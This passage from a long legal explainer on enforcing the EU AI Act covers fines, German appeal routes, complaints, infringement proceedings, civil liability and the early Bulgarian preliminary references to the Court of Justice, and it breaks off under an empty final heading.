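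The recital reproduced by Springlex extends this safeguard procedure beyond high-risk systems to prohibited systems and to systems that breach the transparency rules and present a risk. Authorities can already use it against both kinds.

#### The fine

Article 99 lets a state punish the company as well as order it to change the tool. The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. When setting the fine, the authority must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, how far the company cooperated and whether other authorities have already fined it for the same infringement. The last factor matters because the Act, unlike data protection law, has no lead authority for cross-border cases, so the Polish and Spanish authorities could each open their own proceedings.

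Other companies may be liable too. The AI Omnibus added a breach of Article 25(4) to the list of offences, so a supplier of the tool's CV-reading component could be fined if it has no written agreement on the information the provider needs. An employer in Germany that refuses a rejected applicant the explanation owed under Article 86 could be fined up to €50,000, none of which goes to the applicant.

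### Appeals against orders and fines

Under Article 99(9), reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*, states may have their courts impose fines instead of their authorities if the effect is equivalent. The rule suits countries such as Denmark, where judges impose fines for data protection breaches as criminal penalties. In such a system, the authority must persuade a judge before a company owes a fine. Article 99(10) requires every state to provide effective judicial remedies and due process, whichever method it uses.

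In Germany the Bundesnetzagentur issues both orders and fines. Simmons & Simmons explain that administrative courts review the orders, while the criminal divisions of the ordinary courts review the fines.

The Munich company would first contest a withdrawal order by filing an objection with the Bundesnetzagentur. If the agency rejected the objection, the company could sue in the administrative court in Cologne, which already hears telecoms cases against the agency. An objection or lawsuit normally suspends the order, so the tool could stay on sale for months. The agency can prevent this by ordering immediate enforcement, and the company can then ask the court to restore the suspension. However, challenges to BaFin's orders under the new law do not suspend them, and neither do challenges to certain orders on radio equipment and medical devices.

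The procedure for minor offences applies to the fine. The company has two weeks to object, and if the agency maintains the fine, the file goes through the public prosecutor to a criminal judge. The prosecutor may drop the case only with the agency's consent. The judge hears the evidence afresh and can raise or reduce the fine.

A challenge to a €15 million fine under the AI law would go to the local court in Bonn, where the agency is based, even though local judges mostly deal with matters such as traffic offences and theft. German data protection law sends disputes over fines above €100,000 to a regional court, but the AI law contains no such rule, so the general rule applies.

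The law also leaves open how to calculate fines. It excludes the general German rules on the amount of a fine and on corporate liability because Article 99 already covers these points. Under the general rules, the Federal Court of Justice has accepted an effective compliance system as a reason to reduce a fine. Simmons & Simmons note that it is unclear whether this case law still helps a company fined under the AI Act.

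Because there are two routes, the courts could disagree. For example, the Cologne judges might find the tool lawful after the Bonn judge had upheld the fine. A preliminary reference could settle what the Act means, but not whether the tool disadvantaged women.

If a city administration had bought the tool, the responsible authority could order the city to stop using it but could not fine the city, because German law exempts public bodies from fines. Simmons & Simmons doubt that the exemption is lawful. Article 99(8) requires member states to decide "to what extent" they fine public authorities, which arguably lets them limit the fines but not abolish them. The exemption matters most for people who cannot choose another provider, such as welfare claimants.

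### Complaints, and authorities that do nothing

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* confirms that this right belongs to "any natural or legal person", so the engineer's trade union could also complain. In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur runs a central complaints office. It forwards complaints that other authorities should handle and normally tells the complainant which authority has the complaint.

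The authority must take a complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but the Act sets no deadline and does not entitle the complainant to a decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives complainants a much stronger right. Under its Article 78, they can go to court if the authority does not handle their complaint or does not inform them of its progress or outcome within three months.

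Whether someone can sue an authority that ignores a complaint under the AI Act depends mainly on national law, because Article 85 leaves other remedies untouched. German administrative courts hear claims over inaction, normally once three months have passed, but the claimant must rely on a rule that protects them personally and not just the public. They would therefore have to show that the AI Act's high-risk rules are partly meant to protect individuals in their position.

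Two older judgments of the Court of Justice support opposing arguments. In *Janecek* (2008), a Munich resident living near a busy road could require the authorities to draw up an action plan against air pollution, because the EU limits existed to protect people's health. The engineer could argue that the AI Act likewise exists to protect fundamental rights, and that Article 79 obliges the authority to evaluate a system once it has sufficient reason to suspect a risk. In *Peter Paul* (2004), depositors who had lost money in a failed German bank sought compensation for poor supervision. The Court held that EU banking law allowed Germany to have its supervisor act only in the public interest. An authority could cite this judgment to argue that market surveillance also serves the public as a whole.

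The engineer would have the best chance in court if the authority had not examined a well-documented complaint at all. A court might then order the authority to examine it properly. A court would be much less likely to order a particular result, such as a ban or a fine, because market surveillance authorities choose their priorities according to risk. The engineer could also bypass the authority and sue the employer or the provider in a civil court.

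### How many states have named their authorities

The Future of Life Institute made the latest full count on 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline for naming authorities. Nine member states had designated both kinds.

| Position on 17 June 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Both authorities designated | Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia |
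| Draft law, announcement or one authority only | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Latvia, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Spain, Sweden |
| Neither | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia, Greece |

Germany's law brings the total to at least ten. Others may have followed, since Poland's lower house had already passed a bill in June.

The March 2026 count of eight contact points was unreliable. In the spring, three entries on the Commission's list were still awaiting a final national decision, and the list omitted Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta, which the Future of Life Institute counts as complete.

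Companies must still meet their duties in a country that has no authority, but the usual means of enforcing those duties is missing. When the Future of Life Institute made its count, the prohibitions had applied for more than 16 months, yet a person in Austria or Greece had no designated authority to complain to. The gap also weakens the cross-border procedure. If Germany banned a system and Croatia still had no authority, nobody in Croatia could object within the three months or enforce the ban afterwards.

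The states' delay has also helped companies, because it was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The governments that missed the deadline sit in the Council, which approved the postponement.

### Infringement proceedings against member states

The Commission has warned that it may start infringement proceedings against states that do not designate a market surveillance authority. No such case over the AI Act appears to be public as of early December 2026, 16 months after the deadline for designating one.

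Under Article 258 TFEU, the Commission first sends the member state a letter of formal notice, and the state usually has two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission can issue a reasoned opinion that sets out the breach and a new deadline. If the state misses that deadline, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice. Most disputes end before this point because the state complies.

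The Commission has varied in how quickly it acts against states that fail to name authorities. The Data Governance Act, an EU law on data sharing, has applied since September 2023, and in May 2024 the Commission sent formal notices to 18 states that had not appointed a body to apply it, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds 18 Member States*. They included Austria, Belgium, Estonia and Greece, which still had no AI authority in June 2026. The Commission waited much longer over the Deforestation Regulation, which required states to name authorities by 30 December 2023. EUbusiness' *November 2026 EU infringements package* (2026) reports that the Commission sent formal notices to Bulgaria, Greece, Malta and Poland only on 19 November 2026. At that pace, the first formal notices over the AI Act would go out in mid-2028, after the rules for recruitment and credit scoring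 had begun to apply.

A judgment under Article 258 only declares that the state has broken EU law. Article 260 requires the state to comply, and if it does not, the Commission can bring a second case and ask the Court to impose a lump sum, a daily penalty or both. For directives, the Court can impose a penalty in the first judgment if a state has not notified the national measures that carry them out. This quicker route does not apply to the AI Act, which is a regulation, so a state that still had no national authority for the Act would pay nothing until it lost a second case.

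Article 259 allows one member state to sue another after putting the matter to the Commission, which has three months to give its opinion. Governments seldom do this, and the many that were late themselves have little reason to start now. Individuals and companies can report a state to the Commission but cannot force it to act, because the Court lets the Commission decide whether to bring a case.

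## Claims by individuals, competitors and consumer groups in civil courts

If the Bundesnetzagentur fines the Munich company for its biased recruitment tool, the rejected engineer gets none of the money and would have to seek compensation in a civil court. The AI Act contains no express right to compensation, but under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation from the company responsible.

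The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act gave individuals no rights or remedies, as AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) points out. The final Act gives them two, the right to complain to an authority under Article 85 and the right to an explanation under Article 86. In *Europe Is Looking To Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them*, Lazaro Cabrera and Maier (2026) argue that legislators deliberately stopped there because they assumed that EU law already offered effective remedies. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier, who work at the digital rights organisation Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, concluded from their research that this assumption was wrong.

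A civil court may still be able to hear a claim. National judges must enforce EU regulations, and the Court of Justice has sometimes required them to do so at the request of a private party, even where the regulation mentioned only public authorities.

### When EU law requires a private claim

In the leading case, Muñoz, a Spanish grower, sold a grape variety called Superior Seedless in the United Kingdom. A competitor, Frumar, sold the same variety there under names such as White Seedless, although EU regulations required the correct variety name on each package. Muñoz complained several times to the British inspectorate and sued when it did nothing. The High Court agreed that Frumar had broken the regulations but dismissed the claim because it thought they gave a rival grower no right to sue.

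On appeal, the English judges referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which sided with Muñoz in *Case C-253/00* (2002). It held that regulations by their nature confer rights on individuals and that national courts must protect those rights. It also reasoned that the naming rule would be less effective if only inspectors could enforce it, since breaches are often hard to detect. The same is true of AI rules, because outsiders rarely see how a company has tested its system. But Muñoz was a competitor who wanted Frumar to stop, so the judgment did not settle whether a consumer could claim damages.

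A car buyer raised that question two decades later. His Mercedes had software that reduced the recirculation of exhaust gas below a certain outside temperature, which increased nitrogen oxide emissions. An EU regulation prohibits such devices, mainly to protect the environment. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-100/21* (2023), known as *QB v Mercedes-Benz*, the Court of Justice of the European Union found that EU law also protects the individual buyer. Manufacturers must give each buyer a certificate stating that the car complies with EU rules, and the court held that this creates a "direct link" between manufacturer and buyer. Member states must therefore give the buyer a right to compensation if the device caused damage. They may set the details, as long as they do not make adequate compensation excessively difficult to obtain.

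Compensation has been modest. In June 2023 Germany's Federal Court of Justice set it at 5 to 15 per cent of the purchase price. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets right to compensation* reports a later ruling that courts may, in principle, deduct the benefit the buyer got from using the car. The same ruling made it harder for manufacturers to use official approval as a defence, since approving a car does not necessarily mean that the authority agreed with the manufacturer's view of the device. If judges apply this to AI, a certificate from a testing body will not by itself excuse a provider.

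The AI Act also requires a declaration of conformity for each high-risk system, but the provider draws it up for authorities and business customers. An employer that buys a recruitment tool therefore has a better argument for a direct link with the provider than the applicants the tool ranks do.

In the third case, *Lindenapotheke*, a German pharmacist sought an order to stop a competitor from selling medicines on Amazon until customers could properly consent to the use of their health data. The competitor was accused of breaching the GDPR, which has its own detailed remedies for authorities and the people whose data are used. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that these remedies do not prevent a member state from letting competitors sue as well. It thought such lawsuits could prevent many breaches. The AI Act has far fewer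 remedies of its own, so it should leave at least as much room for national law. But the ruling only permits these lawsuits, so *Lindenapotheke* alone cannot force a country to create them if its competition law does not provide for them.

EU law also does not require a private claim for every breach. In *TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a woman with defective breast implants sued the body that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. The Court of Justice accepted that the EU rules on medical devices protect patients, but it left the certifier's liability to national law. Sierek, a researcher at the Max Planck Institute for private law in Hamburg, tries to reconcile these judgments in *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis*. He concludes that a state must provide a private claim if the rule would otherwise be ineffective. This is most likely where authorities struggle to detect breaches,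 or where the law creates duties between private parties. He therefore expects many duties in the AI Act to require a right to damages, including the prohibitions, the transparency rules and the duties of model providers, but he insists on examining each article separately.

### Suing under German law

National law has to provide the claim, even where EU law requires one. In Germany, the kind of loss matters a great deal. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code protects interests such as health and property, so a person physically injured by an AI system can sue without relying on the AI Act. The section does not cover purely financial loss, such as the salary the engineer would have earned.

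Claims for financial loss usually rely on Section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, under which anyone who culpably breaks a law meant to protect others must compensate them. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The AI Act provisions relating to copyright*, German case law requires that the broken law serve at least partly to protect individuals and that a claim for damages fit into the general system of liability.

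#### Which duties protect individuals

The new ban on AI tools that produce intimate images without consent is probably the best candidate for a protective law, because the legislators justified it by the harm to victims' dignity and private life. According to recital 12 in the text from the Council of the European Union, a provider of an ordinary image generator also breaks the ban if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and the provider has no reasonable safeguards. A woman whose colleague made a fake nude of her could already sue the colleague for violating her personality rights. If the ban counts as a protective law, she could also sue the company behind the generator, and the ban would give the judge a standard for what the company should have done.

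Copyright is more contested. The novelist in the earlier example had no formal right to complain to the AI Office about a developer that ignored her opt-out. Wolters Kluwer argues that she could sue in a German civil court, because the duty to respect opt-outs in Article 53 protects an individual right and authorities cannot check every breach. Her claim could reach further than one for copyright infringement, because EU copyright law normally does not govern training in the United States, but recital 106 of the AI Act extends the duty to respect opt-outs to training anywhere.

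Sierek is more cautious about Article 13, which requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output. Most commentators think it protects third parties too. He disagrees, because a provider would then owe compensation for purely financial losses to an unforeseeable number of people, even for simple negligence. In his view, the deployer's contractual claim under Section 280 of the Civil Code is enough. He argues that EU law requires a balanced minimum of effectiveness, not the maximum.

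So if poor instructions led a bank to misread a scoring tool, the bank could recover its losses from the provider, but the customers it wrongly refused could not. This solution is weak because the bank may not know it refused good customers, or may not care enough to sue. Sierek expects that other articles will often support claims by third parties.

#### Competitors

Section 3a of the German act against unfair competition, discussed in the second part of the Wolters Kluwer article, treats a breach of a law as unfair if the law regulates market conduct in the interest of market participants and the breach could noticeably affect them.

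Suppose an insurer tells customers that its online adviser is a chatbot, as Article 50 of the AI Act requires, while a rival presents its own chatbot as a person called Anna. The first insurer could ask a court to order the rival to stop and could claim damages if it proved that it had lost business. It could do so now, because the transparency rules have applied since August. Customers who talked to Anna could not use this route, since the act's claim for consumers does not cover breaches of this kind.

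German companies usually start with a warning letter asking the rival to promise in writing that it will stop. The rival normally has to pay the sender's legal costs, so sending warning letters has become a business. But the sender cannot recover those costs for breaches of information and labelling duties online. A missing chatbot notice would probably fall under this exception, which would make letters about it less profitable.

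### The case against claims based on the Act

There is a respectable argument that the AI Act does not support private claims for damages. *Copyright and the meta regulation of intermediary services and artificial intelligence* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) contrasts it with the Digital Services Act, whose Article 54 provides for compensation. The AI Act offers only a complaint to an authority, and according to the post, recital 170 suggests that private parties have no other remedy. The GDPR also includes a right to damages, so legislators may have left it out of the AI Act deliberately.

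*Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI* (Micklitz and Sartor, 2024) traces the AI Act's enforcement model to the EU's rules on market surveillance, in which public authorities supervise companies that largely check themselves. Sierek warns that where new rules are unclear, the threat of many lawsuits can make companies abandon lawful products.

But the regulations in *Muñoz* did not mention private lawsuits either, so the AI Act's silence does not settle whether they are allowed. Recital 170 also leaves existing remedies in place, and Section 823(2) predates the Act. According to *Recital 9* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act is also meant to make existing rights and remedies more effective. A company could answer that this recital protects claims under other laws, such as data protection law, and does not create new ones for breaches of the Act.

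Whether a breach can support a civil claim may well depend on the article. A ban meant to protect identifiable victims is a much better basis for a claim than a duty to keep technical documentation. The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on this, so judges in different countries may reach different results.

### The right to an explanation

This debate does not arise under Article 86, which gives individuals an express right against a company or public body. As set out in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of output from a listed high-risk system, except systems for critical infrastructure. If the decision has legal effects or affects a person in a similarly serious way, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main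 elements of the decision.

If a loan officer reads a score and then refuses the loan, the customer can ask what part the score played, even though a human made the final decision. But the article does not set a deadline for the answer or specify how detailed it must be. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, asks the EU for guidelines that would make companies offer explanations without being asked and justify any refusal within a short time. BEUC also wants explanations to be detailed enough for people to recognise a breach of the Act and complain to an authority. Austria's social affairs ministry has commissioned Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), which teaches businesses how to answer requests.

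#### When the right takes effect

On paper, the right to an explanation has existed since 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules in Chapter III but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. A customer refused a loan in autumn 2026 could therefore argue that the right already applies. Annex III lists credit scoring, and a bank can explain its decision even if the provider has not met the technical requirements.

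The argument has two weak points. First, Article 6, which makes the listed systems high-risk, is among the postponed rules. Second, and more seriously, Article 111 exempts operators of high-risk systems that are on the market before the rules take effect and remain unchanged. It exempts them from "this Regulation", not only from Chapter III, and deployers are operators. The exemption covers every scoring tool now in use.

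So the right will probably have no practical effect before 2 December 2027. Even after that, a bank that kept using an unchanged tool from 2026 could refuse a request under Article 86 to explain its decisions. The legislators may not have meant the exemption to cover a simple duty to explain, and the Court of Justice could interpret it more narrowly.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank in Hamburg refuses a customer a loan of €10,000 in December 2026 because a scoring tool rated her poorly. She cannot count on Article 86 of the AI Act yet, but she has a good claim under the GDPR, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), after an algorithm rated a woman too unreliable for a cheap mobile phone contract. According to BEUC's summary, the company must explain, in an intelligible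 form, the procedure and principles that led to the actual score. If it thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The bank might reply that an employee took the decision, so it was not automated. That defence became harder to make in 2023, when the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily. The customer could then ask the scoring agency as well as the bank.

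Consumer credit law also helps her. Under a 2023 directive that member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, people whose creditworthiness a lender assesses automatically can demand an explanation, give their own view and ask a human to review the decision. Because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, it may add little in credit cases even when it takes effect. It will matter more to people like the engineer, if an employer uses a ranking but a human makes the real decision.

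Her claim depends on what the explanation reveals. If the tool had counted another person's debts as hers, and she borrowed elsewhere at 9 per cent instead of 6, she could have the data corrected and claim the extra interest under Article 82 GDPR, about €300 for the first year. She might also get compensation for distress, but she would have to show that she suffered it, because a breach alone is not enough. If the data were accurate and the bank was merely strict, she has no claim, and a court would not normally order the bank to lend.

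If the tool disadvantaged women, equality law would be the better basis. Once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the defendant has to prove that there was none. The same rule would help the engineer against the employer. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier consider this shift in the burden of proof crucial where people cannot see how an algorithm reached its result, although they warn that opaque systems also limit how much it can help. The claimant still has to find the first facts, and an explanation or the documentation that the AI Act requires could be most useful in court for this purpose.

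### Lawsuits by consumer organisations

Few people will go to court over €300. The Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets organisations approved by a member state sue on behalf of many consumers, either to stop a breach or to obtain compensation. The directive covers only the EU laws it lists. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to that list on 27 July 2026, after the AI Omnibus brought the article forward by six days.

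An approved organisation could, for example, ask a court to order a shopping site to disclose that its adviser is a chatbot, without showing that any customer had lost money. Compensation is harder to obtain because the directive creates a procedure, not a new right to damages. The organisation would need a claim under the GDPR, national tort law or another law, and would face the same doubts about the AI Act as an individual would. Article 110 is still relevant to those doubts, since there would have been little reason to add the Act to the directive's list if only authorities could enforce it.

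The directive protects consumers, meaning people who act outside their trade or profession. The engineer probably would not qualify because he or she was looking for work, and neither would a welfare claimant whom a city administration had assessed with AI. Job applicants and welfare claimants are two of the groups the high-risk rules most obviously concern.

Lazaro Cabrera and Maier point to another obstacle, the high cost of such actions and the difficulty of funding them. The directive largely leaves funding to the member states. Under Germany's strict rules, an organisation seeking compensation must show that at least 50 consumers could be affected, and it cannot use an investor who is promised more than 10 per cent of the proceeds. Consumers must also register to receive anything.

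### The AI Liability Directive that never came

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to make fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025 after governments and Parliament failed to agree on it. The directive would have let courts order the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit, if the injured person had already asked for it without success. If a company had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, courts could also have presumed that this fault caused the system's harmful output.

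Under the proposal, an applicant who proved that a provider had trained its recruitment tool on poor data would not have had to reconstruct how this affected the ranking. A judge would still have had to decide whether the duty was meant to protect applicants, so the German question about protective laws would have remained. But every member state would have had to treat a breach of the AI Act as relevant to civil liability, whereas now each country's tort law decides whether it is.

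### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, covers physical harm caused by AI systems. It replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are liable for defective products even if they were not at fault. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can usually sue the importer or another company in the supply chain.

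Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so claims over older devices will continue under the old rules for years. If a state is late, an injured person cannot rely on the directive itself against a manufacturer, under the principle from *Marshall*. In *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*, a policy paper on Italy, Sacchetto and Carrer want national laws to specify who is liable, what the claimant must prove and which deadlines apply.

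#### Disclosure and presumptions

A patient cannot inspect the software in a medical device, so Article 9 allows a court to order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. Lazaro Cabrera and Maier criticise this rule because the duty begins only when a lawsuit is under way. Without the evidence, people may not dare to sue, or may settle for too little. The withdrawn directive would have closed this gap for high-risk systems.

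Article 10 then allows courts to presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer did not hand over evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
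| The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use | The product was defective |
| The product was defective and the damage is typical of such a defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The rule in the second row lets claimants rely on the AI Act. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems on accuracy, robustness and human oversight are mandatory safety rules, so claimants can use a breach to establish a defect without having to show that the Act itself gives a right to damages.

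#### What a claimant can recover

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and the loss of private data. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The directive removes the €500 threshold for property damage, and states can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability. It does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial loss, so it does not apply to a refused loan or a rejected job application. Companies cannot claim under it, and nobody can recover the price of the defective product itself.

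Claimants normally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity. Their rights end ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that appear late. In most countries a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. Developers of self-learning systems may try this defence often, though they remain liable for defects caused by updates they control.

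### An injury from an AI-controlled pump

Suppose a man in Cologne buys an insulin pump in March 2027. Its software predicts his blood sugar and sets the dose. One night the pump gives him far too much insulin, and he spends two weeks in hospital and loses part of his income.

The man can sue the manufacturer without proving carelessness. The hospital's records and the pump's dose history should make his claim plausible, and the court can then order the manufacturer to disclose its tests and incident reports. If he was using the pump as intended, he can argue that such an overdose is an obvious malfunction, in which case the court would presume a defect. The manufacturer would then have to show another cause, such as a wrongly attached sensor. If he wins, he can recover his treatment costs and lost income, and German law also allows compensation for pain.

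He could not yet rely on the AI Act, because its high-risk rules for medical devices apply only from 2 August 2028. Any breach of a mandatory safety rule would have to be a breach of existing medical device law. If the pump had stopped working and he had noticed in time to avoid harm, he would have no claim under the directive, because a broken pump is a matter between him and the seller.

In a 2015 case about pacemakers, the Court of Justice ruled that a device can count as defective if others in the same series have a potential defect, without proof that the device itself is faulty. Many pumps may run the same model, so evidence about one patient's overdose could support other patients' claims to have their pumps replaced.

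### What civil courts have decided about AI

As of early December 2026, no civil court appears to have upheld a claim for breach of the AI Act. Judges have instead decided AI cases under older laws.

In May 2026 the Munich I Regional Court ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, a summary had linked a publishing house and its subsidiary to scams and subscription traps by mixing them up with unrelated companies. Google argued that it only displayed information from other websites, so it should be liable only after someone had pointed out an obvious violation. German courts had accepted this argument for ordinary search results, but the judges rejected it here because the summary included new conclusions and claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Relying on the Civil Code,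 they ordered Google to stop. The order is provisional, and it is not known whether Google appealed.

The court also held that the AI Act did not apply. It reasoned that the parts of the Act already in effect only allowed a complaint to an authority and did not affect other remedies. This supports the view that the Act leaves existing claims intact. The ruling is weak evidence that a breach of the Act can never support a claim, because the case was about false statements, which the Act does not prohibit, and the transparency rules did not yet apply.

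In November 2025 the same Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics. Nägele, Henn and colleagues (2026) report in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* that, in a photographer's case against the creators of an AI training dataset, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg allowed the download of the photograph because the opt-out was not in machine-readable form. That could limit claims under the AI Act too, since Article 53 refers to the same kind of opt-out. If the novelist had only written on her website that she objected to AI training, a German court might reject both claims.

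Consumer organisations have also begun to sue. In May 2025 the consumer centre of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The centre relied on data protection law and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest platforms. The court refused, and Meta began training a few days later.

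## How national courts, the Commission and the Court of Justice divide the work

No civil court appears to have based a judgment on the AI Act so far, but one will eventually have to decide what an article means. Without a common court, judges in Lisbon and Helsinki could interpret the same text differently for years. Article 267 TFEU addresses this problem through the preliminary reference, which lets a national court ask the Court of Justice what EU law means or whether an EU act is valid.

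### How a preliminary reference works

Suppose the rejected engineer asks a Munich labour court to order the employer to explain its decision under Article 86. The employer replies that its recruiter only glanced at the ranking, so the decision was not based on it. In June 2028 the judge concludes that the case depends on how much weight the ranking must have had for Article 86 to apply.

The judge alone decides whether to ask the Court of Justice. The engineer and the employer can suggest a question, but neither can insist on one or take the case there themselves. A court whose judgments nobody can appeal must refer any question of EU law that it needs to answer, unless one of three exceptions applies. VATupdate's *AG Bobek's opinion on the duty of national courts of last instance* (2021) sets out these exceptions, which come from the 1982 *CILFIT* judgment. The court need not refer if the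 answer cannot affect the outcome, if the Court of Justice has already settled the point, or if the meaning of the rule leaves no reasonable doubt. Later in 2021 the Court kept these exceptions and required last-instance courts to explain why they rely on one. Because there is hardly any case law on the AI Act, the highest national courts will probably have to refer questions about it often.

If the Munich judge refers the question, the case goes through these steps:

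1. The judge pauses the lawsuit and writes an order that sets out the facts, the national rules, the question and why the answer matters.
2. The Court of Justice translates the order and sends it to the parties, the member states and the Commission, which have about two months to comment in writing.
3. The Court may hold a hearing. If the case raises a new point of law, an Advocate General usually proposes an answer in a public opinion.
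4. The Court rules on what Article 86 means. It does not decide whether the employer broke it.
5. The Munich judge resumes the lawsuit and must follow the ruling. Courts in other countries follow the same interpretation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has begun to publish the written comments submitted to it, according to its *Judicial activities*. In AI cases, these should show how the Commission and the governments interpret the Act, including where they disagree.

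References took 16.9 months on average in 2025, down from 17.2 in 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). At that pace the Munich court would have its answer around November 2029, and the losing party could still appeal. The Court seldom speeds up a case. Gaudissart, in *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, counts 88 cases in 2025 in which someone requested or proposed a faster procedure. The Court used such a procedure in only seven cases that year. The fastest takes 3.4 months on average and is for matters such as asylum and child abduction, so a dispute about a job application would not qualify. Since October 2024, the General Court has answered references on six subjects, which include VAT and air passengers' rights but not AI.

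The long wait discourages some judges from referring questions to the Court of Justice, and habits also differ between countries. French courts sent 17 references in 2025, while courts in much smaller Bulgaria sent 42.

### The first references on the AI Act

The first three references on the AI Act all came from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria. None has led to an interpretation of the Act so far.

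#### Yettel Bulgaria

The telecoms company Yettel sued a customer over unpaid mobile phone bills. According to Inside Global Tech, the customer argued that the company's automatic billing was a decision covered by Article 86, so he was entitled to an explanation. The first reference, C-806/24, reached the Court on 25 November 2024, less than four months after the Act entered into force and long before Article 86 applied.

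The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions from the Sofia court. The court asked whether a customer may know which algorithm calculates the bill and what data goes into it, whether a judge may demand the source code, and whether a human judge must be able to review the result. It also asked whether lawyers or senior judicial officers of high moral standards must be involved when a company uses such a system. Seven of the questions do not mention automation and concern matters such as whether Yettel could base its compensation for early termination on the standard fee when the customer had been paying a promotional one.

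Parsa (2025), in *L’intelligence artificielle et protection du consommateur, quand l’addition ne passe pas*, expected the case to make the Court rule on central issues such as access to source code, but no answer to the 17 questions appears to have been published. In July 2025 the Sofia court sent a second reference in the same dispute, C-502/25. The Court had probably rejected the first by then, because the Sofia court would have had little reason to send another while the first was pending. This is an inference, and Smith still treated the first case as undecided in May 2026.

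On 18 December 2025, five months after the second reference arrived, the Court rejected it as manifestly inadmissible. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) gives a lack of sufficient information as the ground. A national court has to explain why it needs an answer and how the EU rules relate to the national law that applies to the dispute. Because the ground concerns how the Sofia court presented its case, the order does not support the view that nobody may invoke the AI Act early.

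The Article 86 argument would probably have failed even with better drafting, because ordinary billing is not one of the listed high-risk uses. The customer's consumer law arguments were stronger and did not depend on the AI Act.

#### DZI

The third reference, C-245/25, comes from a dispute between two Bulgarian insurers, DZI and Lev Ins. An expert prepared a report for the court with software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The software was not intended for the EU market. The expert adapted it to European standards and checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge.

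EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* reduces the Sofia court's ten questions to three issues. One is whether the software is high-risk. The Act lists systems that help a judicial authority research facts and apply the law, but an expert witness is not a judicial authority, so EU Law Radar thinks the software is not high-risk on a literal reading. It also argues that a biased simulation is just as dangerous when an expert runs it as when a court does, and points to the SCHUFA ruling, which depended on how heavily lenders relied on a score.

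Another issue is how much the expert must explain. Courts could hardly use commercial software if he had to account for every calculation in the program, because few suppliers would disclose that much. But if his signature were enough, the explanation would be of little use to the insurer that lost the case.

The Sofia court also asked whether it may refer a question about rules that are in force but do not apply yet, and whether the Act covers relationships that began earlier but still have legal effects. The Court of Justice refuses to answer hypothetical questions, but it has occasionally interpreted a directive before the deadline for putting it into national law. EU Law Radar warns that a positive answer would let judges apply EU laws to disputes that legislators did not yet intend them to cover. That would matter for the AI Act, whose last high-risk rules do not apply until August 2028.

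The case still appears to be pending. Its number shows that it arrived before the second Yettel reference, so the Court has had it for more than 16 months.

#### What the early cases show

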